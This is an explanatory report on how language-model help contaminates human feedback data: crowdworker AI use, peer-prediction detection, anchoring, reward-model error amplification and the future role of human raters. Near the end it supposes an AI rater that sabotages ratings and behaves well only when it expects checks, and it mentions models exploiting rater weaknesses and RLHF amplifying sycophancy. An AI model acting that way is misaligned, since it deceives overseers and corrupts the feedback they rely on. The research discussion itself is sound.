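The keystroke data broadly supported the classifier's results. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, often from the abstract. In 13 of those, the longest passage shared with the abstract made up less than a tenth of it, so the pasted text had probably come from elsewhere. At the stricter threshold, the classifier marked ten of the 13 as machine-written. It marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full, though workers could have retyped a chatbot's answer from another screen.

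The follow-up repeated the test a few weeks later with 161 workers on Prolific and estimated language model use at 33–35%. A second experiment assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, with different combinations of requests and obstacles. With no restrictions, estimated use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when workers were directly asked not to use a language model and saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text. Disabling copy and paste also reduced use. Asking people to summarize "in your own words" made no measurable difference.

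Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model is unreliable. Of 31 people who showed strong signs of model use, only 11 admitted it. Blocking pasting to deter model use also makes the remaining use harder to estimate, because pasting is one of the best clues.

Summaries that the classifier marked as machine-written were much more similar to one another than the rest were (45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity). Part of that gap may come from the method, since texts that a classifier selects for resembling ChatGPT's will tend to resemble each other. The marked summaries also kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40% against 31%). Copying machine-written text may have improved the results for someone who just wants decent summaries, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how people differ.

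Both papers measured AI use in writing tasks, not how often raters let a model choose between two answers. That rate could be lower for quick judgments of tone, where asking a chatbot takes longer than clicking, and higher for comparisons of long answers about tax law. The numbers also date from 2023. Chatbots can now read images, so showing the text as a picture is a much weaker obstacle than it was then.

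### What researchers notice

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing. These are shares of researchers, not workers, and they depend on how hard the researchers looked. Researchers who had run into the problem may also have been more willing to take part.

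The 44 relied mostly on an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion as signs of model use, and 28 mentioned each. Only five used automatic detectors. Nearly all had expected some model use before they started, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check.

After finding suspect answers, 57% of the researchers excluded them, but 14% kept them with no special treatment. The 100 researchers surveyed most often used crowdsourcing to evaluate model outputs, so some of these answers may have ended up in scores presented as human judgments. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

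### Contractors who train commercial models

Companies that train commercial models face the same problem. According to documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and described by Futurism, contributors flooded a Scale AI program with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, some of it written by GPT models. The program was supposed to supply Google with expert contributors.

OpenAI's contractors do work much closer to the ratings used in RLHF. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. All three said that reviewers may not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One called it "the one thing that will get you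 kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts do not show how common the practice is, because dismissals include only the people reviewers caught, and one contractor's impression that "tons" had been caught among thousands is hard to turn into a percentage.

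The instructions for catching undisclosed AI use tell reviewers not to use detection tools such as GPTZero, which the document calls unreliable. They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because evaluators could then hide their AI use better. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very quick work. Most of these signs appear in the written critique, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better but writes the critique by hand would show few of them.

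A ban on AI doesn't guarantee careful judgment either. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

### Why a click gives nothing away

Text detectors rely on habits of wording, so they can't show whether a rater used a model to choose a preference label of "A" or "B". Completion time is still a clue, but a rater can wait before clicking. Test questions with known answers catch raters who click at random, but usually not those who use a capable model.

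Agreement with a good model proves little about whether a rater used AI, because honest raters often agree with the model when both are right. A useful test has to ignore any agreement that the model's answers could have produced.

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from peer prediction, a family of methods for scoring people's answers when nobody knows the correct ones. An earlier version rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts how often their answers match across different items. The subtraction keeps raters from scoring well by always choosing a common label. If only 5% of messages are toxic, someone who always clicks "not toxic" will usually agree with other raters, but their answers will match just as often across different messages, so they will score about zero.

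A rater who copies a model can still do well on that version, because the copied answers change from item to item in roughly the way honest ones do. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the model's labels:

1. The project has a model label the same items, or a sample of them.
2. It sorts the items into groups by the model's label.
3. Within a group, it compares a rater's answer on an item with a randomly chosen colleague's answer on that item. A match earns a point.
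4. It then compares the rater's answer with the same colleague's answer on another item from the group. A match costs a point.
5. It averages the results within each group, then combines the groups according to their size.

For a choice between two labels, the expected score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_k P(k)\,\bigl[P(\text{match on same item}\mid k)-P(\text{match across items}\mid k)\bigr]$$

where $k$ is the model's label. With more than two options, the method first works out from the data which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance, and counts those as matches.

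### An example with three raters

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each say which of two answers is better. Ana and Ben judge for themselves, and Cal copies the model. On eight items where the model prefers A, they choose:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| Ben | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| Cal | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |

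On another eight items the model prefers B, and the pattern is the same with the letters swapped.

Every pair of raters agrees on 75% of items, so ordinary agreement can't show who is copying. The earlier version of peer prediction can't either. It pools all 16 items and subtracts how often two raters' answers match on different items, which is 48% for every pair, from how often they match on the same item, so every pair scores 27 points.

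Sorting the items by the model's label separates Ana and Ben from Cal. In the first group, there are 56 ways to pair Ana's answer on one item with Ben's answer on a different item, and 34 of them match (61%). Ana and Ben match 75% of the time on the same item, so each scores 75 − 61 = 14 points from the other. Cal gives the same answer throughout the group, so he matches each of them 75% of the time whether the items are the same or different, and scores 0. Averaged over both colleagues, Ana and Ben each score 7 and Cal scores 0. The difference comes from items like the seventh, where Ana and Ben independently rejected the model's choice.

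In this example, an easier check is that Cal matches the model on all 16 items. That check is weaker with real data, because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run and the rater may use a different chatbot from the project's. But the score can't distinguish a rater who copies the model from an honest one who happens to agree with it every time. The honest rater would also get zero, having added nothing to the model's labels that the method can detect.

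### What the method assumes, and how it performed

Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns a higher expected score than "naive strategies", in which a rater judges some items and copies or guesses on the rest. The adoption rate describes almost the same behaviour. The proof mainly requires that, after accounting for the project's model labels, two careful raters' labels still have more in common than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful rater. This condition generally held in their tests with five language models when the project used the same model as the copiers.

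That proof doesn't cover raters who form a judgment and then blend it with the model's answer. To cover them, the project's labels would have to account for nearly all the similarity between the copiers' answers, and between those answers and the truth, and the tests showed that they don't. Raters who anchor do something like blending, as do raters who read both answers, ask a chatbot, and defer to it when unsure, although Zhang and colleagues regard blending as complex and impractical for ordinary cheats.

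To test detection, the researchers replaced up to a fifth of the raters in a set of real labels with simulated ones who copied GPT-4 on every item. They replaced others with simulated raters who guessed or nearly always chose the most common label. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original rater outscores a randomly chosen fake one, where 50% is no better than a coin flip. The figure in brackets marks the bottom tenth of trials.

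| Labels | Earlier peer prediction | With the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 84% (75%) | 85% (81%) |
| Offensive | 92% (88%) | 94% (91%) |
| Toxic | 89% (83%) | 91% (87%) |
| Preference between two answers | 70% (43%) | 85% (77%) |

The improvement is small for the first three and large for preferences, the kind of label used in RLHF. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. A rater who copied GPT-4 would therefore look excellent until the project accounted for GPT-4's own labels. Projects often don't need model labels for every item, since labels for half of them were usually enough to beat the earlier version.

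These copiers were in some ways easy to detect, because they never judged an item themselves and the project knew which model they used. When a project doesn't know the model, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. They also treated all the original raters as honest, though some may have been copying already. The method also assumes that human judgment is the standard. If a current model is clearly better than the raters, any agreement among raters that its answers don't explain may come mostly from shared mistakes, and the method would reward raters for those mistakes.

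Some original raters scored below the average fake one, so a low score is a poor reason to dismiss a rater. It is better used to flag a batch of labels or to choose whose work to examine. For a small but important set, such as the 700 blind labels in the plan above, prevention is more practical. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory sessions or supervised online work when a study needs unaided answers, and a few fact-checkers could label 700 sentences that way.

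## What training on anchored feedback does to a model

Some labels that raters copied from a model will get past any check, and projects that openly show raters the model's suggestions collect such labels by design. In training, whether the wrong labels follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. A reward model can average out scattered mistakes, but it will learn a mistake that raters keep making in the same kind of case.

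### What a reward model learns from wrong labels

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It converts the difference between two answers' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that a rater prefers answer A:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater chooses either one. A 1-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a 2.2-point lead raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$ over all pairs. The penalty is largest for pairs where the model scored the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one.

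Suppose raters judge many pairs in which one answer is honest about its sources and the other cites an invented study. Judging for themselves, they would pick the honest answer 90% of the time, and the reward model would learn to score it about 2.2 higher. If they also misclick on a random 20% of pairs, they pick the honest answer 74% of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10). The gap shrinks to about 1, but the honest answer still scores higher, and more labels would make that result more certain.

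Now suppose that instead of misclicking, the raters see suggestions from a model that always prefers the answer with the invented study. If they adopt half of the suggestions without judging the pair, they pick the honest answer only 45% of the time. The reward model then scores the answer with the invented study 0.2 higher, and more labels of this kind make the mistake more certain. The suggestions may still improve the dataset as a whole if the model judges other kinds of pairs well.

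A model's errors teach a mistake only if they share a feature the reward model can detect, such as invented sources. Errors spread randomly across pairs would weaken the signal, as misclicks do.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing training labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the reward model scored 0.804 on the standard RewardBench test, close to its score without noise. With half replaced it scored 0.757, and with all replaced it scored 0.532, roughly what guessing would give.

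### Why more raters may not help

Suppose five raters choose between two labels, and each independently errs on 20% of items. Their majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same item, which happens on 5.8% of items.

If all five raters see a suggestion that is wrong on 10% of items, with an adoption rate of 0.5, each rater errs on 10% of the items where the suggestion is right and 60% of the items where it is wrong. That 60% is made up of 50% from adopting the suggestion and 10% from the rater's own mistakes. Over all items, a single rater's error falls from 20% to 15%, but the majority's error rises to 7.6% because the majority is wrong on 68% of the items with a wrong suggestion. About nine in ten of the majority's errors now repeat the model's, compared with one in ten without the suggestion.

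Recruiting more raters doesn't solve this:

| Raters per item | Majority wrong, no suggestion | Majority wrong, with suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 8.5% |

As the number of raters grows, the unaided majority's error would approach zero, while the assisted majority's would approach 10%, the model's own error rate. Showing raters the suggestion improves the labels if a project can afford only one rater per item, but makes them worse if it can afford five.

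A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many independent raters a group is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters and $r$ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In the example, $r$ is about 0.18, so the five assisted raters are worth 2.9 independent ones. Adding raters can't raise that number above $1/r$, or about 5.7. Strictly, the formula describes how much the raters' average varies, not how often their majority is wrong.

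The example overstates what real projects would lose, because unaided raters also share some errors. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, majority voting raised accuracy much less than it would have with independent raters. When voting adds less accuracy, a project loses less if suggestions make its raters' errors more alike.

When an RLHF project collects only one label per pair, the reward model still does something like a majority vote by fitting one set of scores to thousands of similar pairs. The assisted labels in the example would be 85% right instead of 80%. Training would average away many of the scattered errors and keep the shared ones.

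### How training magnifies a small bias

Scattered errors do more harm when raters also share a slight bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers labeled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

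To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on labels of different quality, each with the same 3-point lean towards "sad":

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Classifier's lean towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 15 points |
| Random | 50% | 50 points |

When labels are only weakly related to the faces, predicting "sad" more often is one of the few reliable ways to match the labels. The classifier trained on random labels predicted "sad" every time. The same could happen with preference labels if raters are unsure about most pairs and a suggestion nudges them all slightly in one direction, although this experiment used faces and an ordinary classifier, not a reward model.

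RLHF can magnify a bias again when it trains the language model against the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the idealised version of RLHF they study, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ to a request $x$ as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

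Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. When $\beta$ is small, a behaviour becomes more common whenever answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. When $\beta$ is large, a few answers with extreme scores can determine whether the behaviour becomes more common.

In the earlier example, the invented study had a lead of only 0.2. Suppose the language model originally invents studies in 30% of its answers, and all answers of each kind get the same score. Training raises that share to 54% with $\beta=5$ and to 76% with $\beta=10$. If the errors had come from the misclicks instead of the suggestions, honesty would have had a lead of about 1, and inventions would have almost disappeared at either setting. The effect is small if the model hardly ever invents studies before training. But a model that fails to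 spot invented studies when it judges answers may well produce them when it writes, so the assistant's mistakes could occur where training can amplify them most.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts just enough from the scores of agreeable answers to stop sycophancy from increasing. It works because the developers know which behaviour to penalise, which they don't if raters have followed a model's unnoticed mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) takes a more general approach to biases that arise from raters' states, with an audit that looks for correlated errors.

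### Preferences that people don't notice losing

A suggestion should most influence raters who have no firm opinion, and some evidence suggests that many preferences are not firm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After some choices, participants saw the answer they had picked on a new page and were asked to explain why they chose it. Four times per person, the page showed the other answer instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of cases, the reasons they gave fitted the answer they had rejected.

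Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is related to anchoring but differs because nobody suggested an answer before participants chose, and the swap came afterward, so the 91% is not a rate of wrong labels. The page also showed one answer on its own, without its letter, so some people may have forgotten the wording. In 34.5% of cases, the reasons still fitted the original choice even though the person hadn't objected. But people who will defend either answer probably have little basis for resisting a suggestion.

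Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly reversing up to half of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in the smaller of two models, while the larger model took 33%. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points, so a team that tracked only accuracy could easily miss the change.

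A smaller lead is not necessarily a problem. Misclicks halved the lead in the invented-study example without changing which answer won, and a reward model trained on noisier labels ought to be less confident. Wu reports a more serious failure when 50% of labels were reversed. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was then no better than picking at random. But labels reversed half the time contain no information, so this result shows little about realistic error rates.

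The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing a random 30% of labels changed the smaller model's choice on 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% that were the closest calls changed it on 40%, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. If raters defer to suggestions mainly on close calls, their errors may do more harm than the same number of random errors would. Wu did not test this with real suggestions or base the reversed close calls on any model's mistakes.

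Scattered labeling errors may also lead reward models to rely more on crude features like length, because the labels carry less information about quality. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

### When one model's labels train the next

When raters follow a model's suggestions, its mistakes can enter their labels. A second model trained on those labels can then suggest the same mistakes to raters, and because developers usually train models more than once, this can repeat each round. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) warns that annotators of medical text who rely too much on a model would feed its own outputs back to it.

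Whether the mistake persists can depend on a fairly sharp threshold in how often raters adopt suggestions. In the invented-study example, raters who adopt half of the suggestions choose the honest answer 45% of the time. The next reward model therefore also favours the invented study, and if its preferred answer becomes the new suggestion, the third round is the same as the second. If raters adopt only 40% of suggestions, they choose the honest answer 54% of the time. The next model then favours the honest answer, and the mistake disappears after one round.

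The effect also depends on how the model chooses its suggestions. If it suggested each answer as often as raters had chosen it, instead of always suggesting the most popular one, the share of honest choices would recover from 45% to 68% and then 79% over the next two rounds, with an adoption rate of 0.5. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) makes the same point with photographs of health workers whom nobody could identify as doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always gives the likelier label will label everyone a nurse, and retraining on its labels makes the imbalance worse. A model that assigns "nurse" two-thirds of the time keeps the original balance.

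Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. In each round, people add $m$ new labels of their own and the current model adds $k$. If a model is never more biased than its training data by more than $\delta$, then

$$\text{bias added by the loop}\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With an adoption rate of 0.5, half of the new labels are effectively the model's, so the limit is $2\delta$. At 0.9, it is $10\delta$. The limit holds for any number of rounds, as long as people keep adding labels that the model hasn't influenced. In one of the image experiments, retraining made the model both more accurate and more biased, so a rising test score would not have revealed the bias.

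*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays to train models that predicted death, then simulated how doctors' trust in the predictions affected later updates. In the simulation, a doctor who trusted a wrong prediction of death moved the patient to palliative care, the patient died, and the record then appeared to confirm the prediction. When doctors fully trusted the model, false alarms kept increasing as it was updated, and it ended up worse than a model that had never been updated. Lower trust slowed the increase. In one test, false alarms rose while a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk stayed stable, so anyone relying on that measure would have missed the damage.

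Labeling is less extreme, because a wrong suggestion changes the recorded label but not the item being labeled. House prices fall in between. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) argues, mostly from theory, that sellers' reliance on automated valuations makes the valuation model more confident, which encourages more reliance.

### Experiments with real people

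Glickman and Sharot measured part of such a loop. A new group judged 300 sets of faces alongside the classifier that leaned towards "sad". For each set, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's output, and could then change their answer. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block.

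This weakens the case for treating a rater's first answer as a blind label. The rater gives it before seeing the suggestion for that item, but may have absorbed the model's tendencies over many earlier items. The result also supports keeping blind raters off assisted items. The researchers did not complete the loop by training a second classifier on the shifted answers. They also found that working with an accurate AI system improved people's judgments, and that the amplification did not occur when people learned from other people's answers.

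Beck, Lee and colleagues found no general amplification in a real labeling project. When each student's model kept learning from that student's labels of pandemic tweets, the students accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second, after the models had begun to adapt. Individual students differed widely, and the models changed most for those who corrected them most. But the study could easily have missed a slow drift, with six students and only 70 new tweets each in the second round.

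### What would damp the loop

Adding blind labels, which come from raters who saw no suggestion, can raise the share of labels favoring the honest answer above half, so that the next model learns the right preference. In the invented-study example, raters choose the honest answer 45% of the time at an adoption rate of 0.5. If 15% of the labels were blind, the overall share would rise to about 52%. At an adoption rate of 0.8, however, more than 44% of the labels would have to be blind to pass half. A blind sample large enough to measure a mistake well may still be too small to correct it through training.

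Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, found that models degraded less when updates kept the original, uncontaminated data than when newer records gradually replaced it. Correcting even some of a model's errors also helped. A model with a 20% false-alarm rate held up better than one with a 10% rate when people corrected a random half of the first model's errors and none of the second's. Removing bad labels afterwards was much harder. On one dataset, none of the three methods the researchers tried could find errors caused by the model better than chance. The researchers recommend taking a random sample of patients and recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see the model's prediction.

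Using a different model as the assistant breaks the loop only for mistakes the two models don't share. The raters in the example will choose the honest answer 95% of the time if the second model detects invented studies, but nothing changes if it makes the same mistake as the first. Rival models often give the same answers, as Berzak and colleagues' programs did.

The strongest protection against anchored feedback comes from checks that don't rely on a rater's judgment. A developer can run a program's tests or look up whether a cited study exists. These checks still need careful design, since a faulty program can pass a weak test. They are also little help in deciding whether a reply was tactful or explained a diagnosis too bluntly.

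### Strong reward models built with AI help

AI-assisted preference data can still produce good models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the company Skywork AI describes eight reward models trained on data that people and language models had sorted together. The best averaged 88.6% on seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times as large.

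The company's annotators could use search engines and chatbots but were not allowed to rely entirely on a chatbot's answer. They had to check facts with a search engine and run code with a language model. Over eight rounds, other language models labeled more pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The researchers used the human labels to find pairs the current reward model got wrong and choose new pairs like them. They then extended the process to tens of millions of pairs without further human labeling.

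One of their experiments comes close to comparing blind and assisted preference labels. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model with each:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
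| Also AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided labels may be noise. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is too large to be noise. But that procedure combined chatbots with web searches, running code and stricter rules, so the experiment can't show how much the chatbots contributed, or whether annotators copied any of their mistakes. In a related test, filtering the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points, which suggests that people contributed something the models could not.

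The tests would reveal some shared errors. Several of the seven include questions with objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a reward model that had learned a false rule in those subjects would lose points. One also checks whether a reward model can judge an answer's content regardless of its style. On matters of taste or tact, though, the correct answer is somebody's judgment, and a mistake that the test's labelers also made would be scored as correct.

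Average scores can also hide rare but serious mistakes. If a type of answer appears in 2% of test pairs, a reward model that gets all of those pairs wrong loses at most two points, less than Skywork's procedure gained. The large-scale stage could even have preserved such a mistake, because it kept pairs without relabeling them when the current reward model gave their existing labels high confidence.

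The tweet study also trained matched classifiers on assisted and unassisted labels, and those trained on assisted labels did better on the experts' tweets. But the model that made the suggestions had learned from those same tweets, so the test favoured whatever the classifiers had picked up from that model. The labels covered topics and opinions, not preferences between answers.

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on blind preference labels and on labels from raters who saw a model's verdict, so the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs of responses with or without the verdict of a model that had been given a known mistake, such as favoring responses that cite invented studies. They would then train one reward model on each set of labels, and a language model against each reward model.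 Comparing how often the two language models invented studies would show whether the mistake had passed through the raters. Most parts of this experiment already exist in the work of Wu and of Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

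## How far training still depends on independent human judgment

Blind labels are expensive, so a developer has to decide which judgments need them. Coyne's three roles for raters help with that decision. Raters may extend the designers' views, supply evidence, or exercise authority on the public's behalf. Coyne doesn't discuss anchoring, but the definitions imply fairly clearly that a model's suggestion does different damage in each role.

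### What a suggestion damages in each role

Raters who extend the designers' views try to give the answers the designers would have given. Coyne puts InstructGPT's contractors in this group because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In this role, a model's suggestion does harm only where it differs from what the designers want. If a model matches the designers more often than contractors do, it can replace the contractors. The designers still have to label some items before seeing the model's answers, so that they have independent labels to compare them with. Coyne recommends this role for questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, since a company may decide how its own product talks.

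Other questions have a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. Raters' labels are evidence about that answer, so when a person disagrees with a more accurate AI rater, the AI's label should usually be kept. But a less accurate person can still help find the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI rater is right on 900 of 1,000 items with two possible labels, and a person who makes unrelated mistakes is right 75% of the time. They will disagree on 300 items, which include 75 of the AI's 100 errors. An expert who checks only those 300 will find three-quarters of the errors. If the person sees the AI's answers first and adopts half of them without judging the item, they will disagree on only 150 items, which include about 38 of the errors.

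Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Coyne advises developers to keep the share of raters who gave each answer, because disagreement is part of what they are trying to measure. If 40% of people find the lyric offensive, but as raters they accept a model's "not offensive" suggestion half the time, the recorded share falls to 20%. A model might predict the true share well, perhaps better than a small panel would. But checking whether its predictions still hold requires new answers from people who haven't seen them.

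Reasonable people disagree on some questions that no fact would settle. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but the choice to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Coyne would let a random or representative group decide, like a small legislature, and have the company agree to accept the result.

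Being accurate doesn't entitle an AI rater to take over this last role, just as a perfect election forecaster would have no right to appoint the winner. Human raters can take advice, as legislators do, but the group's decision loses its authority if members approve a suggestion without considering the question, especially when the suggestion comes from the company's own model. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its raters as experts or representatives while largely keeping control itself. A company could do this unintentionally by showing the public its model's preferred answer and then reporting that the public chose it.

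Few projects give raters this kind of authority today. Coyne identifies two research papers that clearly do, one of which describes a way for developers to choose which groups of people determine a classifier's output.

### What supplies the feedback now

Feedback for training now comes from people who compare outputs, AI models that rate outputs against written principles, and programs that check task results. Developers confirm in public documents that people still take part, but disclose little about how much of the work people do.

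According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the company pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In preference selection, people compare answers, and RLHF depends on these comparisons. In adversarial testing, they try to make the model misbehave.

Experts also judge some of the model's most important tests. To estimate whether the model could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic had specialists work with it and score its help on a fixed scale. In a separate exercise, biologists had 16 hours to design defences against engineered pathogens with the help of language-model experts, and independent specialists graded the results. Scores sometimes differed widely, with two chemists rating the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable expert and a third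 giving it a zero. If all three had seen a suggested score first, Anthropic might not have learned how much they disagreed.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long public document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and says that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses these written principles to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. People still write the principles, but not alone, since the constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors. A model's draft can anchor someone writing a principle as easily as someone labeling an answer, and a principle affects far more answers than a label does.

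Researchers use the term "verifiable rewards" for training on tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests and mathematics problems with known answers. Anthropic doesn't mention such tasks in its short account of its training process.

OpenAI's documents leave similar gaps. Its public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra lists public, partner, synthetic and human-generated text, but gives only their combined size, more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, models or programs.

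Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that AI raters are trained with human input and evaluated with human judgments, "as is the case today". An AI rating may therefore depend on earlier human ratings and reflect any anchoring in them.

Anthropic describes its paid workers but doesn't say whether they see a model's suggestions while they work, or what share of the final feedback comes from their choices. Knowing what raters see would help most in judging how independent the feedback is. A developer could publish both facts without revealing much about its methods.

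### Moving people to principles and audits

One view is that people should stop rating individual answers and instead write principles and audit AI raters. The best argument is that AI raters are often better than people at rating. Jain and colleagues' system was right nearly 13 percentage points more often than the average unassisted person. AI ratings are also far cheaper. Coyne cites early studies in which training on AI rankings worked about as well as training on human ones, or better.

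Written principles are easier to scrutinize than 33,000 sets of rankings, because anyone can read a constitution and object to a sentence in it, but nobody can work out what values that many rankings express by reading them. If raters mostly approve a model's suggestions, a company gains very little by paying for their approval. It would do better to pay fewer people to make careful judgments without the suggestions.

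But a model given a principle such as "avoid harmful answers" still has to determine what counts as harmful, and Coyne points out that it does so using what it absorbed from its original training text. The designers therefore have the least control where the wording is vague. Someone has to check how the model applies the principle to real cases, which again requires human judgments of individual answers, though far fewer of them.

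Who writes the principles also matters. Under Coyne's scheme, designers who write their own principles are extending their own views. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, which gives them a better claim to public authority. In another variation, a model infers principles from existing human ratings. If those raters had followed a model's suggestions, that model's preferences could become written rules that appear to come from people.

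Audits have to be large to find rare failures. If a failure affects a share $p$ of answers, and an auditor notices a share $c$ of the failures they see, then a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about

$$n\approx\frac{3}{p\,c}$$

randomly chosen answers. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, an auditor who notices 70% of them would need to read about 4,300. An auditor who sees the AI's verdict first and adopts half of its verdicts would notice only 35%, and would need about 8,600. Moving people from rating to auditing therefore saves a great deal of labour, but it makes the independence of the remaining judgments more important.

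### The case for keeping people

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become clearly better overall. They give three reasons, which don't all support the same kind of human involvement.

Jain and colleagues argue that people and AI systems will probably go on making different mistakes. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that is better on average may still do badly on certain problems. A model in training can also learn to exploit its rater's weaknesses, which is harder when people and AI with different weaknesses rate it together. This argument depends on current abilities, and better models could overturn it. In the paper's own data, routing the least certain sentences to unassisted people added less than two percentage points to overall accuracy, an advantage Jain and colleagues call a "moving target".

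One argument is that people are more accurate by definition on questions of value, because the question is what people want. Values also change, and AI systems will face situations that no one has considered before. An AI system might predict people's answers well, but checking its predictions requires asking them. This is a strong argument for asking people regularly, but a weaker one for having them rate everything, since a well-designed survey of a few hundred people might answer the question. Raters are also the best authority only on their own preferences, not on what millions of other users want.

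Their third reason is that a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Good results on earlier tests would not rule this out, because such a system could behave well whenever it expected someone to check. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against that.

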